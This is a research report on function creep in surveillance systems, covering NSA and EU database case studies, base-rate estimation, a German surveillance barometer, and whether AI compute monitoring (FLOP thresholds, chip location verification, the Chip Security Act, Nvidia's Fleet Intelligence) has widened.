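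But some oversight worked without a leak. In January 2009 the government told the surveillance court that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the required standard of suspicion. Walton responded by requiring the agency to get the court's approval for almost every search for about six months. The court's 2011 restrictions on cable collection also came before Snowden's leaks, and its 2017 intervention followed the government's own report. The German and Irish cases challenged published laws, and both began years before the leaks.

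In its secret cases, the surveillance court corrected how the NSA ran a programme but did not question the programme's basic legality until the public knew about it. In 2009, Judge Walton restricted searches of the phone records but left the bulk collection in place. Leaks seem to have mattered most where an expansion rested on a secret reading of the law, because nobody outside the government could challenge that reading. Where the law was public, opponents could go to court without a leak.

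Exposure alone was not enough either. The 2013 leaks revealed both the bulk collection of phone records and surveillance under section 702, but Congress banned only the bulk collection and renewed section 702 in 2018 and 2024. The privacy board had found little value in the phone records, but in its 2014 report it judged the section 702 programme valuable and mostly lawful. These findings probably reflected real differences between the programmes, so they don't show how much the board changed the outcome. They do suggest that an oversight body with access to the files can influence which powers survive the debate after a leak.

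## How often does function creep happen?

A short search of the web and research preprints found no study that gives a base rate for function creep, meaning the share of all monitoring systems, famous or not, that expand beyond their original purpose. A longer search might find one. A legislature would want to know this rate when deciding which safeguards a new monitoring system needs.

The sources cited here show that function creep happens, but not how often, because that would also require a count of the systems whose uses did not widen. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* calls surveillance function creep a "well-documented pattern" and cites Koops and other legal scholars. Koops, however, opens his article by calling function creep a well-known phenomenon, then corrects this to a "well-referenced" one. Privacy International's *The rise of the Surveillance Databases* says that states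 have sought to open unrelated databases to police and security agencies, often in the name of fighting terrorism.

The closest empirical studies don't measure how often function creep happens. *Criminal Data Function Creep* examined the criminal records of 104 New Jersey residents to find out how background checks harm people, for example through incorrect data. *The effectiveness of DNA databases in relation to their purpose and content* reviewed research published between 1985 and 2018 on whether police DNA databases work. In *Privatsphäre*, a collection of essays on privacy since the attacks of September 2001, Straub (2023) writes that nobody can even roughly quantify how much Europe's "surveillance burden" has changed since then.

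### Why famous cases can't supply the rate

Selection bias arises when researchers notice cases because of the outcome they are studying. A database put to new uses attracts lawsuits, news stories and journal articles, while one that does the same job for thirty years attracts very little of this attention.

Suppose a country has 100 monitoring systems and 20 of them expand. Suppose also that scholars and journalists write about 80% of the systems that expand and 5% of the rest. They would then cover 16 systems that expanded and 4 that did not. A reader who counts the published cases would conclude that 80% of systems expand, when the true figure is 20%.

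The size of the error depends on how much more attention expansions get. In the example, an expanding system is 16 times as likely to attract a writer. The same 20 published cases could come from very different worlds:

| Attention to an expansion, compared with a system that held | True share that expanded |
|---|---|
| The same | 80% |
| 4 times as much | 50% |
| 16 times as much | 20% |
| 36 times as much | 10% |

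Nobody has measured this ratio for surveillance, so we can't estimate the true rate of function creep from the published cases. Adding systems that kept to their purpose, such as nuclear safeguards and Germany's lorry toll, doesn't solve the problem. Those cases are useful for studying restraint, but they attract attention because the systems didn't creep.

### Expansions that a count would miss

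Other biases, such as secrecy, make function creep look rarer than it is. In 2012, a careful researcher using public sources would have found no bulk collection of phone records under section 215, although the surveillance court had approved it in 2006. If outsiders learn of only three in four expansions and find 20 among 100 systems, about 27 actually expanded.

Young systems also distort the count because they have had little time to change. Sweden's 1973 surveillance law would have counted as a success in any survey before 2007.

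For this reason, a rate means little without a period. If a system has a 5% chance of widening each year, its chance of widening at least once in *n* years is:

*1 − 0.95^n*

If a system has a 5% chance of widening each year, the chance that it has widened is 10% after two years, 40% after ten, 64% after twenty and 87% after forty. Two researchers who sampled systems of different ages could therefore disagree about whether few or most systems widen, even if the yearly risk was identical in both samples. A sample of mixed ages can also mislead. If half the systems are two years old and half are twenty, about 37% of the sample will have widened, although the rate is 10% in the younger group and 64% in the older one.

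The formula also assumes the risk is the same every year. Many expansions followed attacks or other crises, so a quiet decade may be a poor guide to the next one.

### What should count as an expansion?

A study of function creep could count any new use of a system, or only uses that its founders had ruled out. Germany's lorry toll counts under the first definition because its data was later used for official statistics. It does not clearly count under the second, since statistics about road charging are close to what parliament had approved. Singapore's TraceTogether counts under both, because a minister had said its data was only for contact tracing.

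The measured rate of function creep can depend on how the term is defined. Kornweitz, who thinks designers build such systems to be repurposed, would expect a rate close to 100%. Koops's definition would give a lower rate because it excludes many expansions that parliaments openly debated. Counting only breaches of the law would give a lower rate still.

### Six European databases

One way to reduce selection bias is to examine every system in a category, whether or not its use expanded. The European Union's six large home-affairs databases are a convenient group. They mainly hold data about people who are not EU citizens, and their rules are public.

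The table draws mainly on Vavoula, in *The ‘Puzzle’ of EU Large-Scale Information Systems for Third-Country Nationals*, with later laws added.

| Database | Founding purpose | Police access | Main later changes, up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schengen Information System (SIS), running since 1995 | Security in the area without internal border checks, through border control and police work | From the start | Wider access from 2004; fingerprints and linked alerts in laws of 2006–07; return orders in 2018; a new type of alert proposed by Europol, the EU police agency, in 2022 |
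| Eurodac, 2003 | Deciding which country must handle an asylum claim | Added by a 2013 law | More people and more data under a 2024 law, in operation since June 2026 |
| Visa Information System (VIS), 2011 | A common visa policy, with seven narrower aims including internal security | Agreed in 2008, before it opened | Identity checks in 2019; long-stay visas and residence permits in 2021 |
| Entry/Exit System (EES), 2025 | Recording short-stay visitors as they arrive and leave, and supporting internal security | In the 2017 founding law | Identity checks in 2019 |
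| European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), due to start in late 2026 | Screening visa-free travellers before they leave home | In the 2018 founding law | Identity checks in 2019 |
| ECRIS-TCN, still to open in June 2026 | Finding which EU country holds a foreigner's criminal record | Criminal-justice use from the start | Checks for visas and travel authorisations in 2021 |

Eurodac is the best-known case in the group. *How to Do It Right* (2022), a paper on biometric border control, calls it a "famous example" of function creep. Its founding law let officials process fingerprints in the central database only to apply the EU's rules on which country is responsible for an asylum claim. In 2004, a year after Eurodac opened, EU leaders called for the bloc's databases to work together more effectively. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, soon suggested letting security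 authorities search Eurodac for suspects in serious crimes. After four proposals, the EU opened the database to police and Europol in June 2013.

The police could search asylum seekers' fingerprints only in cases of terrorism or other serious crime, and only with an overriding public-security reason. They normally had to try their national fingerprint databases, those of other member states and the VIS first. Even with these limits, the fingerprints became available for a purpose that the original law had excluded.

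The newest version of Eurodac adds names, photographs, scans of travel documents and information about whether a person poses a security risk, according to the Czech police announcement *Spuštění nového systému Eurodac* (2026). It also stores data on people found staying in the EU illegally and people brought ashore after a rescue at sea. sud.ua's *Poland launched the updated Eurodac* cites Poland's interior ministry as saying that the minimum age for collecting data has fallen from 14 to 6. Eurodac held 7.1 million sets of fingerprints before the update, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*.

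In 2019, two laws linked the whole group of databases, which the EU had kept apart. Vavoula (2020), in *Interoperability of EU Information Systems*, explains that they created a single search screen, a shared system for matching fingerprints and faces, and a tool for spotting people who use several identities. They also created a common store of identity data from every database except the SIS. Where national law allows it, police can check the fingerprints of someone they have stopped against this store, for example if the person has no reliable identity document. Officers investigating serious crimes can also learn whether a database holds a record on someone before they get permission to open it.

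The Commission argued in its defence that no new authority would gain access to the data. Vavoula replies that the same authorities can now use the data for new purposes, including some that the laws setting up the databases didn't list. In 2010 the Commission had said that a single overarching EU information system would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction" of privacy. The 2019 design keeps the underlying databases separate, so it isn't quite the system the Commission had rejected, but Vavoula thinks the common store comes close.

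### What six databases can show

The rate of function creep among these six databases depends on the definition. Later laws added uses, users or data to all six, so the rate is 100% on the broadest definition. If only police access added after a database opened counts, the rate is 17%, because this happened only with Eurodac. But the other five already allowed police or criminal-justice use when they opened, so among databases that opened without police access, the rate is one out of one.

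The newer laws also make function creep harder to detect, because they start with more purposes. In 2013 the Commission left police access out of its first proposal for the EES because of concerns about proportionality. It later withdrew that proposal, then revived the plan with police access included after the terrorist attacks of 2015. The 2017 law made police use one of the system's founding purposes, so the expansion is visible only in a comparison with the first proposal.

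The SIS, Eurodac and the VIS ran for about nine, ten and eight years before their first clear expansion. That is three expansions in roughly 27 combined years of operation, or about 11% a year. With only three events, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 32%, which is too wide to be much use. The calculation can't include the other three databases because they had already been changed in law before they opened.

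Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the expansions were independent. The same institutions wrote all the laws, often in response to the same attacks, and a count would include the 2019 reform several times even though it was one political decision. The databases also mostly cover foreigners, who cannot vote in EU elections. A system that monitored voters might meet more resistance. When some governments suggested extending the EES to EU citizens in 2015, the idea stalled over their right to free movement.

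The group also has some selection bias, since researchers already knew that EU border databases had a reputation for growing. It can show that widening was normal in one family of systems, including ones little known outside the field, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of function creep in bank reports, phone taps or factory inspections.

### The surveillance barometer

A better measure would follow many powers over time. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg, Germany, is building one. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* (Kilchling, Ellebrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes it in six steps.

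The researchers first listed the ways German authorities can gather data about people's homes, communications, online activities, finances and movements in public. They then collected the laws that allow this and found about 3,500 provisions and sub-provisions.

In the third step, they score each provision for severity (*S*) and for safeguards (*M*) on scales that run up to 10. Severity depends most on how private the information is. The safeguards score gives most weight to how serious the crime or threat must be and how much suspicion the authorities need. A formula combines the two into a measure of intensity (*NI*):

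*NI = S − S × (0.15 × M / 10)*

A power with a severity of 8 and a safeguards score of 8 gets 7.04. If its safeguards score fell to 2, it would get 7.76. The researchers limited the effect of safeguards to 15% so that secretly searching someone's computer could not score about the same as a routine request for a phone customer's details just because the law protects the computer better.

The fourth step measures how often authorities use each power, relative to population size, and converts the result to a scale of 1 to 10. The scale is logarithmic because authorities use some powers in a handful of cases a year and others in millions. The fifth step multiplies frequency by intensity to give a score between 1 and 100. The last step combines these scores into indices for different agencies, regions and types of surveillance.

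Only the legal half works so far, because most agencies can't yet supply figures on use. The researchers have scored the laws in force in 2022 and have nearly finished updating the scores for 2023 and 2024. Some agencies still compile annual counts by going through paper files. Others have case-management software with automatic counting switched off, partly to prevent managers from unlawfully monitoring staff performance. Kilchling and colleagues say they cannot determine whether the burden of surveillance in Germany has changed over the past decade or more.

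Yearly scores would show whether that burden rose or fell, but they might not reveal a change of purpose. Suppose parliament extended a power from terrorism to petty theft and changed nothing else. The seriousness of the crime makes up a quarter of the safeguards score. Even if that factor fell from 10 to 1, the formula would raise intensity by only about 3% of the severity score. The aim of the surveillance is a separate factor, but it also accounts for only about 3% of severity. A large increase in use would raise the frequency score, but the barometer would not show that the new purpose had caused it.

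The weights are also open to dispute. When Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on the storage of phone and internet records in 2010, the majority called the intrusion "particularly serious", while one dissenting judge called it minor. A fixed scoring system makes such judgements consistent, which helps when comparing years, but someone still has to choose the weights.

### A study that could settle the rate

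Researchers could estimate the base rate of function creep by using old statute books and budgets, rather than scandals, to list every monitoring system that several countries adopted between, say, 1990 and 2005. They could then draw 200 at random. Each system would have had at least twenty years to expand beyond its original purpose.

One team would record each system's founding purpose from the law and the public case for it, without looking at what happened later. A second team would trace the system's history year by year, noting new purposes, users, people covered, data, thresholds and safeguards. For each change, it would separately record whether the founders had ruled the change out and whether the change came through a breach, an existing but unadvertised power or an open amendment. Two people would code each case independently, so that readers could see how often the coders disagreed.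 Systems that closed early would count only for the years they operated.

If 20% of the sampled systems had widened, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points either way. That would be enough to distinguish a rate of one in five from a rate of four in five. Testing a particular safeguard would be harder. If only 50 of the systems had a sunset clause, for example, the margin for that group would be about 11 points.

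Secrecy would remain the hardest problem. The researchers could check their results against declassified files and inspectors' reports, and test how the rate would change if a quarter or half of all expansions were still hidden. The published figure would probably be a minimum, especially for intelligence systems.

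## What monitoring of AI chips and computing exists, and has it widened?

Monitoring of AI computing is too new for a study of that kind, because the first government rules on it date from 2023. But several AI rules have already gone through drafts and amendments, and one company has changed how it uses its own tracking software.

### Which training runs governments hear about

Several laws apply to AI models based on the number of FLOP used to train them. A developer can estimate this number before training from the number of chips and the length of the run.

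| Law | Threshold | Who receives reports | What developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, applied to these models since August 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | That a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, within two weeks |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | State Office of Emergency Services | Serious safety incidents and, from large developers, summaries of some risk assessments |
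| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours |

Of these, only the EU law makes developers report a model because of its size. Under the two state laws, size determines who must comply, and the required reports concern safety. California's emergency office may also pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, so the law allowed for other users of the reports from the start.

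The United States briefly had a broader federal system. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This first American attempt at compute reporting lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short to show whether it would widen.

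### How cheaper computing widens a fixed threshold

A run of 10^26 FLOP is expensive today. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform almost 10^15 operations a second at a common training precision, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip manages 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes:

*10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours*

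That takes 100,000 chips roughly a month and, at $2 per chip-hour, costs about $140 million. If faster chips or lower rents halve the price twice, the same run costs about $35 million.

| Price of the same computing | Run at the EU threshold | Run at the US states' threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $2 per chip-hour | $14 million | $140 million |
| After one halving | $7 million | $70 million |
| After two halvings | $3.5 million | $35 million |

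These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, so they understate what a new developer would spend. They still show how a threshold set for a few rich companies can come to cover many more. Falling computing prices widen the reach of a fixed compute threshold, just as inflation widened the reach of the $10,000 bank report. When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models were known to exceed it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30.

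A second test can slow this effect. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a small firm will not face them just because computing gets cheaper. New York's legislature originally chose a cost test, which covered a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP only if the computing also cost over $100 million. Once the price of computing had halved, a run would have needed about 1.4×10^26 FLOP to cost that much, so the effective threshold would have risen as computing became cheaper. Later amendments replaced the cost test with the revenue test.

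### Why better algorithms create pressure to lower it

Developers also learn to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose better methods halve the amount needed each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched in two years by one that takes 2.5×10^25, which would fall below the state laws' threshold but not the EU's. If the ability was dangerous enough to justify reporting, regulators will have a reason to ask for a lower threshold.

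A lower threshold would cover the efficient model along with every less capable model of the same size. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed rule therefore covers more models without anyone changing it, and better algorithms create an argument for widening it further by lowering the threshold. *Beyond Training* adds that developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing when it runs, which thresholds based on training do not count.

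The EU and California laws both include a process for updating what they cover. The European Commission can change the EU threshold to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered, but the legislature has to make any change. Both processes allow thresholds to rise as well as fall. The Commission's power more closely resembles the clause that let the FCC extend CALEA to broadband, because in both cases a regulator can act without a new statute.

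### How a chip can show roughly where it is

Training thresholds depend on developers reporting honestly. Location verification would check where the chips are, and its main purpose so far is to enforce American export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers evade these controls by buying advanced chips legally through a company in a country such as Malaysia, relabeling them and shipping them to China.

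Satellite navigation is a poor solution because its signals are easy to fake and often cannot get through data-centre walls (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The leading alternative measures delay. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The signature identifies the chip, and the round-trip time *t* limits how far away it can be:

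*maximum distance = v × t / 2*

Here *v* is the speed of the signal, about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 kilometres of that server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is roughly 1,900 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 19 milliseconds. Timing the chip's responses to several servers narrows the area further.

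The method gives an area instead of an address. Dorsey (2026), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, puts its precision at the level of a country. Identifying the country is harder near some borders. A 500-kilometre circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China, so a server in Hanoi would need to receive a much faster reply to rule China out.

Dorsey points out that an attacker can add delay but cannot remove it, so tampering enlarges the area where the chip could be. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports critics' concern that smugglers could hide a chip's location behind a proxy server. A proxy would fool a check based on internet addresses, but it should be much less effective against one that requires a signed reply, because a proxy in Malaysia would have to forward the challenge to the chip in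 China and wait for the answer. Someone who extracted the chip's key could still defeat the signed-reply check.

Missing and slow replies are a bigger practical problem. CSIS notes that some data centres have no outside internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Network congestion can also slow replies from chips that are where they should be. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate, but seldom proof of smuggling.

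*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion. It found that delay-based checks backed by physical inspections would be the most robust and feasible system, and would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also said that the shortcomings had received too little attention.

Cost estimates vary with what they include. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier think-tank study, said a software solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSIS estimates about the same for the software update alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects delay checks to become better value than inspections as the number of chips grows. By all three estimates, cost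 is unlikely to prevent a large chipmaker from building the system.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress has been considering a law on chip tracking since May 2025. Its original stated purpose was to stop controlled chips from reaching China (Reuters (2025)). The first version, the *Chip Security Act*, sponsored in the House by Bill Huizenga, required location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he filed for the House defence bill in June, changed many of the details.

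| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification within 180 days | An approved security mechanism within a year |
| Trigger for a report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or has been tampered with | Failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern", if Commerce adopts this duty |
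| Government record | Commerce may record each chip's location and current user | The same |
| Who must supply data for the record | Companies with export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips, among others |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

The first change made the law more flexible. An exporter might comply through delay checks, on-site audits or regular statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) included these options by July 2025. Commerce would decide which options were acceptable and could set different requirements for different regions and companies.

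The June amendment could widen the reporting trigger in one way and narrows it in another. Under the 2025 bill, a company had to report only when it had evidence of a problem. The amendment could require a report when a company cannot rule out a problem after a reasonable time to fix the mechanism. A chip switched off in a warehouse might then lead to a report if nobody could account for it another way. The 2025 trigger covered any unauthorised location, but the new one covers only destinations of concern, which are countries under an American arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds.

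Commerce would hold the central record, but it would not have to run the technical system. CSET recommends that an independent organisation, certified by the department's export-control bureau, operate the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Huizenga's amendment neither requires nor forbids this.

The amendment sets no date for deleting the records and has no sunset clause. It applies the confidentiality rule in existing export-control law, which restricts public disclosure, but doesn't add a ban on using the records for other purposes. It also applies that law's exemption from the usual federal procedures for rulemaking and court review, though it separately requires public consultation. The firms that fought FinCEN's $200 border order relied on those procedures.

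At least one supporter has already proposed a second use for the record, which does not yet exist. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, argues that keeping the record should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future AI treaty. That might be a good use, but it is a different purpose from catching smugglers.

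The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the House committee's version would require ten more government employees and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also found that the bill would newly require companies that do not need an export licence to supply information on request. The office expected these companies to have the information already and to comply at little cost.

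### Is workload verification still in the bill?

Workload verification would let the government see what a chip is computing. In March 2026 an official of ITI, a technology trade group, warned that the latest version of the Chip Security Act raised the possibility of requiring it (DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*). He argued that even a hint of such a requirement would worry foreign customers.

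The 2025 bill supports his reading. It required Commerce to study "workload verification methods" and ways of changing how illicitly acquired chips worked. The study could cover any national-security or foreign-policy objective that Commerce thought appropriate, a scope far wider than smuggling. Commerce then had to mandate any additional mechanism it judged suitable.

The June 2026 amendment does not mention verifying workloads or modifying smuggled chips, and it drops the open-ended foreign-policy objective. But it still directs Commerce to examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. A future official could argue that checking workloads is such a method. The amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but this wording does not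 prohibit Commerce from requiring one.

The trade group's warning was accurate for the original bill but out of date by June. The monitoring proposal became narrower under criticism, before it could be used to collect any data.

### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, as supporters of section 702 had wanted to do with their measure. By mid-July they expected it to be in a package of amendments to the Senate version (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

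On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include the Act in the final defence bill. The Act had changed little during the negotiations, according to people familiar with them (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Negotiators had not yet released the text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill, so the tracking requirement remained a proposal. The final wording could also differ from the June amendment on the points most relevant here.

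### Nvidia's customer tool

While Congress debated, Nvidia built its own tracking software. In December 2025 it presented the tool, now known as Fleet Intelligence, as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. The software would track computing performance and estimate chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that it could also check the chips' health and integrity. Customers could choose whether to install the software, which Nvidia described as "opt-in".

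On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool. The tool would verify which chips the providers had and where, for Commerce Department audits (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

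Within a year, a product for managing equipment had gained a law-enforcement purpose and a government user, and some customers had lost the safeguard of choosing whether to install it. These are changes in three of the six dimensions used to compare earlier cases. The data may not have changed, because Nvidia's description of the audits covers the identity and location of chips but not the performance data that the same software can collect.

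The change was partly foreseeable, because press reports connected the software with smuggling from the start, in December 2025. Infobae, an Argentine news site, says Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. Nvidia described the software's original purpose as fleet management, but detecting smuggled chips was an obvious second use.

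The tool also weakened an argument against the bill. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements untested and possibly unworkable. According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this, but by the end of November it was requiring customers to use software that did much of what the bill called for. The cost objection disappeared in a similar way in Volokh's street-camera example, although Nvidia was also under strong political pressure that autumn.

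### From where chips are to who uses them

A chip's location gives little information about how it is being used. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Chinese companies can rent computing from a foreign data centre without importing any chips, and even a perfect location check would find every chip where it should be.

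American export controls have begun to depend on who uses the computing power. Under a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and some other countries (Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator may also need a licence before it starts serving such a firm with chips it already has. The rule creates no central register of computing jobs, but operators must now know more about who their customers are.

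A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce regulate the renting of computing power. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes the bill as a response to Chinese firms' use of rented chips abroad. CSIS would go further and require cloud providers to monitor high-risk AI workloads, much as banks have to check their customers. In the same analysis, CSIS doubts the value of tracking chips, so scepticism about one kind of monitoring can lead to support for a more revealing kind.

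Foster says he will propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would check its licence before connecting. Under the Chip Security Act, officials would learn that a chip had gone missing but would not be able to disable it, whereas Foster's system could make a chip's use depend on continuing permission. Infobae does not report who would issue the licences or on what grounds they could refuse one.

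### Has any of it widened?

The answer depends on whether a measure is law, a proposal or a company's own policy.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| US compute reporting under the 2023 order | Revoked | Ended |
| EU AI Act threshold | In force | Covers more models as training runs grow; no change in the figure |
| California and New York thresholds | In force in California; enacted in New York | New York changed its test before the law took effect |
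| Commerce rule on overseas data centres | In force | Wider export controls, from the chip's destination to the customer |
| Chip Security Act | Proposed | Narrower study of new mechanisms; more companies must supply data |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposed; passed by the House | Would extend controls to rented computing |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia's policy | Wider in purpose and users; compulsory for some customers |
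| Foster's chip licences | Announced, with no bill yet | Would add control over operation |

Fleet Intelligence is the clearest case of an existing monitoring system gaining a new use. No statute had set its purpose, so none needed amending. Nvidia announced the change, which makes it a weak fit for Koops's idea of an imperceptible transformation. The EU threshold fits better, because the law can reach many more developers without a change in wording. But those developers are still training models of the size the law was meant to cover, and the Commission can raise the threshold if it covers too many.

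## What does the record imply for AI monitoring, and which limits would hold?

Most of the systems in the historical record monitored people, such as phone users, bank customers and drivers. AI chips sit in data centres and mostly belong to companies, so governments might be able to monitor them without the same risks. How much the risks differ depends on the measure. A processor that inspects everything entering and leaving a chip has a lot in common with a wiretap, whereas some checks would reveal only the chip's rough location.

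### Why chips differ from phones

Few organisations own large numbers of data-centre AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and 18 colleagues, estimates that these made up about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. The paper recommends leaving consumer hardware out of monitoring as far as possible. Large companies can also defend themselves better than most people can. A study of workload verification was dropped from the Chip Security Act after industry criticism.

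A chip's location also reveals less than a phone's, because a chip may stay in the same rack for years instead of travelling with its owner. Supporters of the Act say a timing check is precise to about 50 miles. A single server could confirm that a chip is that close only if it received a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so many checks would be less precise.

Rival governments might also share control of AI monitoring, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency, whereas no rival had a say in how the United States used its citizens' phone records. This difference is hypothetical for now, since the chip-tracking plans closest to adoption are purely American.

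### Why the record still applies

A seal on a uranium container can show only whether someone has opened it, but an AI chip can run many kinds of program and already measures its own activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that Nvidia's H100 has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic with other chips. Engineers could adapt these to report how much computing a customer does. Ansari considers the counters too easy to tamper with to be used against a hostile operator, so they would work best on companies that cooperate.

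Outside observers can learn a lot even without those counters. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who disguise their work.

A location check could share a channel with this richer data. Supporters offer the reassurance that the check would need no new hardware, because it would use the secure connections Nvidia already maintains for managing customers' chips. Workload reports could use those connections too.

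AI also makes collected data cheaper to analyse. The bank reports left unopened by US police show how much a shortage of staff can limit a monitoring system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years.

Reading all of the roughly 25 million bank reports filed in a year would cost an agency about $105 million if clerks spent five minutes on each at $50 an hour. Processing them with a language model would cost about $25,000, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per report and a price of $1 per million tokens. People would still have to check the model's output for mistakes, but the agency could afford to search every report instead of a few.

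Some designers also want chip monitoring to have more than one use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say researchers cannot foresee every policy use and should give governments flexible tools to choose from later. This flexibility is sensible when the danger is uncertain, but it may leave the original purpose too vague for anyone to show later that a government has exceeded it.

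### Which past cases fit which AI measures

| AI measure | Closest past case | Similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds in FLOP | The $10,000 bank report | A fixed number covers more as costs change | Dozens of developers instead of millions of customers |
| Compulsory location checks | CALEA | Companies maintain a function for the state | The check carries no conversations |
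| A government record of chip locations and users | Records from closed US gun dealers | Data from ordinary sales becomes a list of owners | The buyers are mostly companies |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Flock's number-plate readers | A commercial tool gains official users | Flock's customers can search one another's data |
| Workload verification | UN monitoring equipment in Iraq | Devices inside a rival's site can pick up secrets | Encryption might hide most details |
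| Chip licences that can expire | Henan's health codes | Officials can withdraw permission remotely | The licence restricts computing, not movement |
| Treaty inspections of data centres | Nuclear safeguards | Rivals share control | Chips have far more uses than uranium |

Licences give the government the most direct power, because officials could stop a company's work remotely. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could help governments suppress dissent or help powerful companies bend the rules in their favour. They think remote shut-off may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A location check gives officials much less power, since they would still have to find the chip and act against its owner.

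Gomes cites a 2024 paper by Vipra as showing that function creep makes misuse of chip controls likely rather than speculative. The historical cases support the concern, but they don't establish that misuse is likely, because nobody knows what share of monitoring systems expand.

### Would it help to leave the data with companies?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say companies would hold the location data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It says government agencies would get no live feed, and companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering.

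This describes the timing check fairly but omits that the bill would let the Commerce Department keep a record of chip locations and users. The group also says the bill bans kill switches, but the sentence it quotes says only that the bill does not require them.

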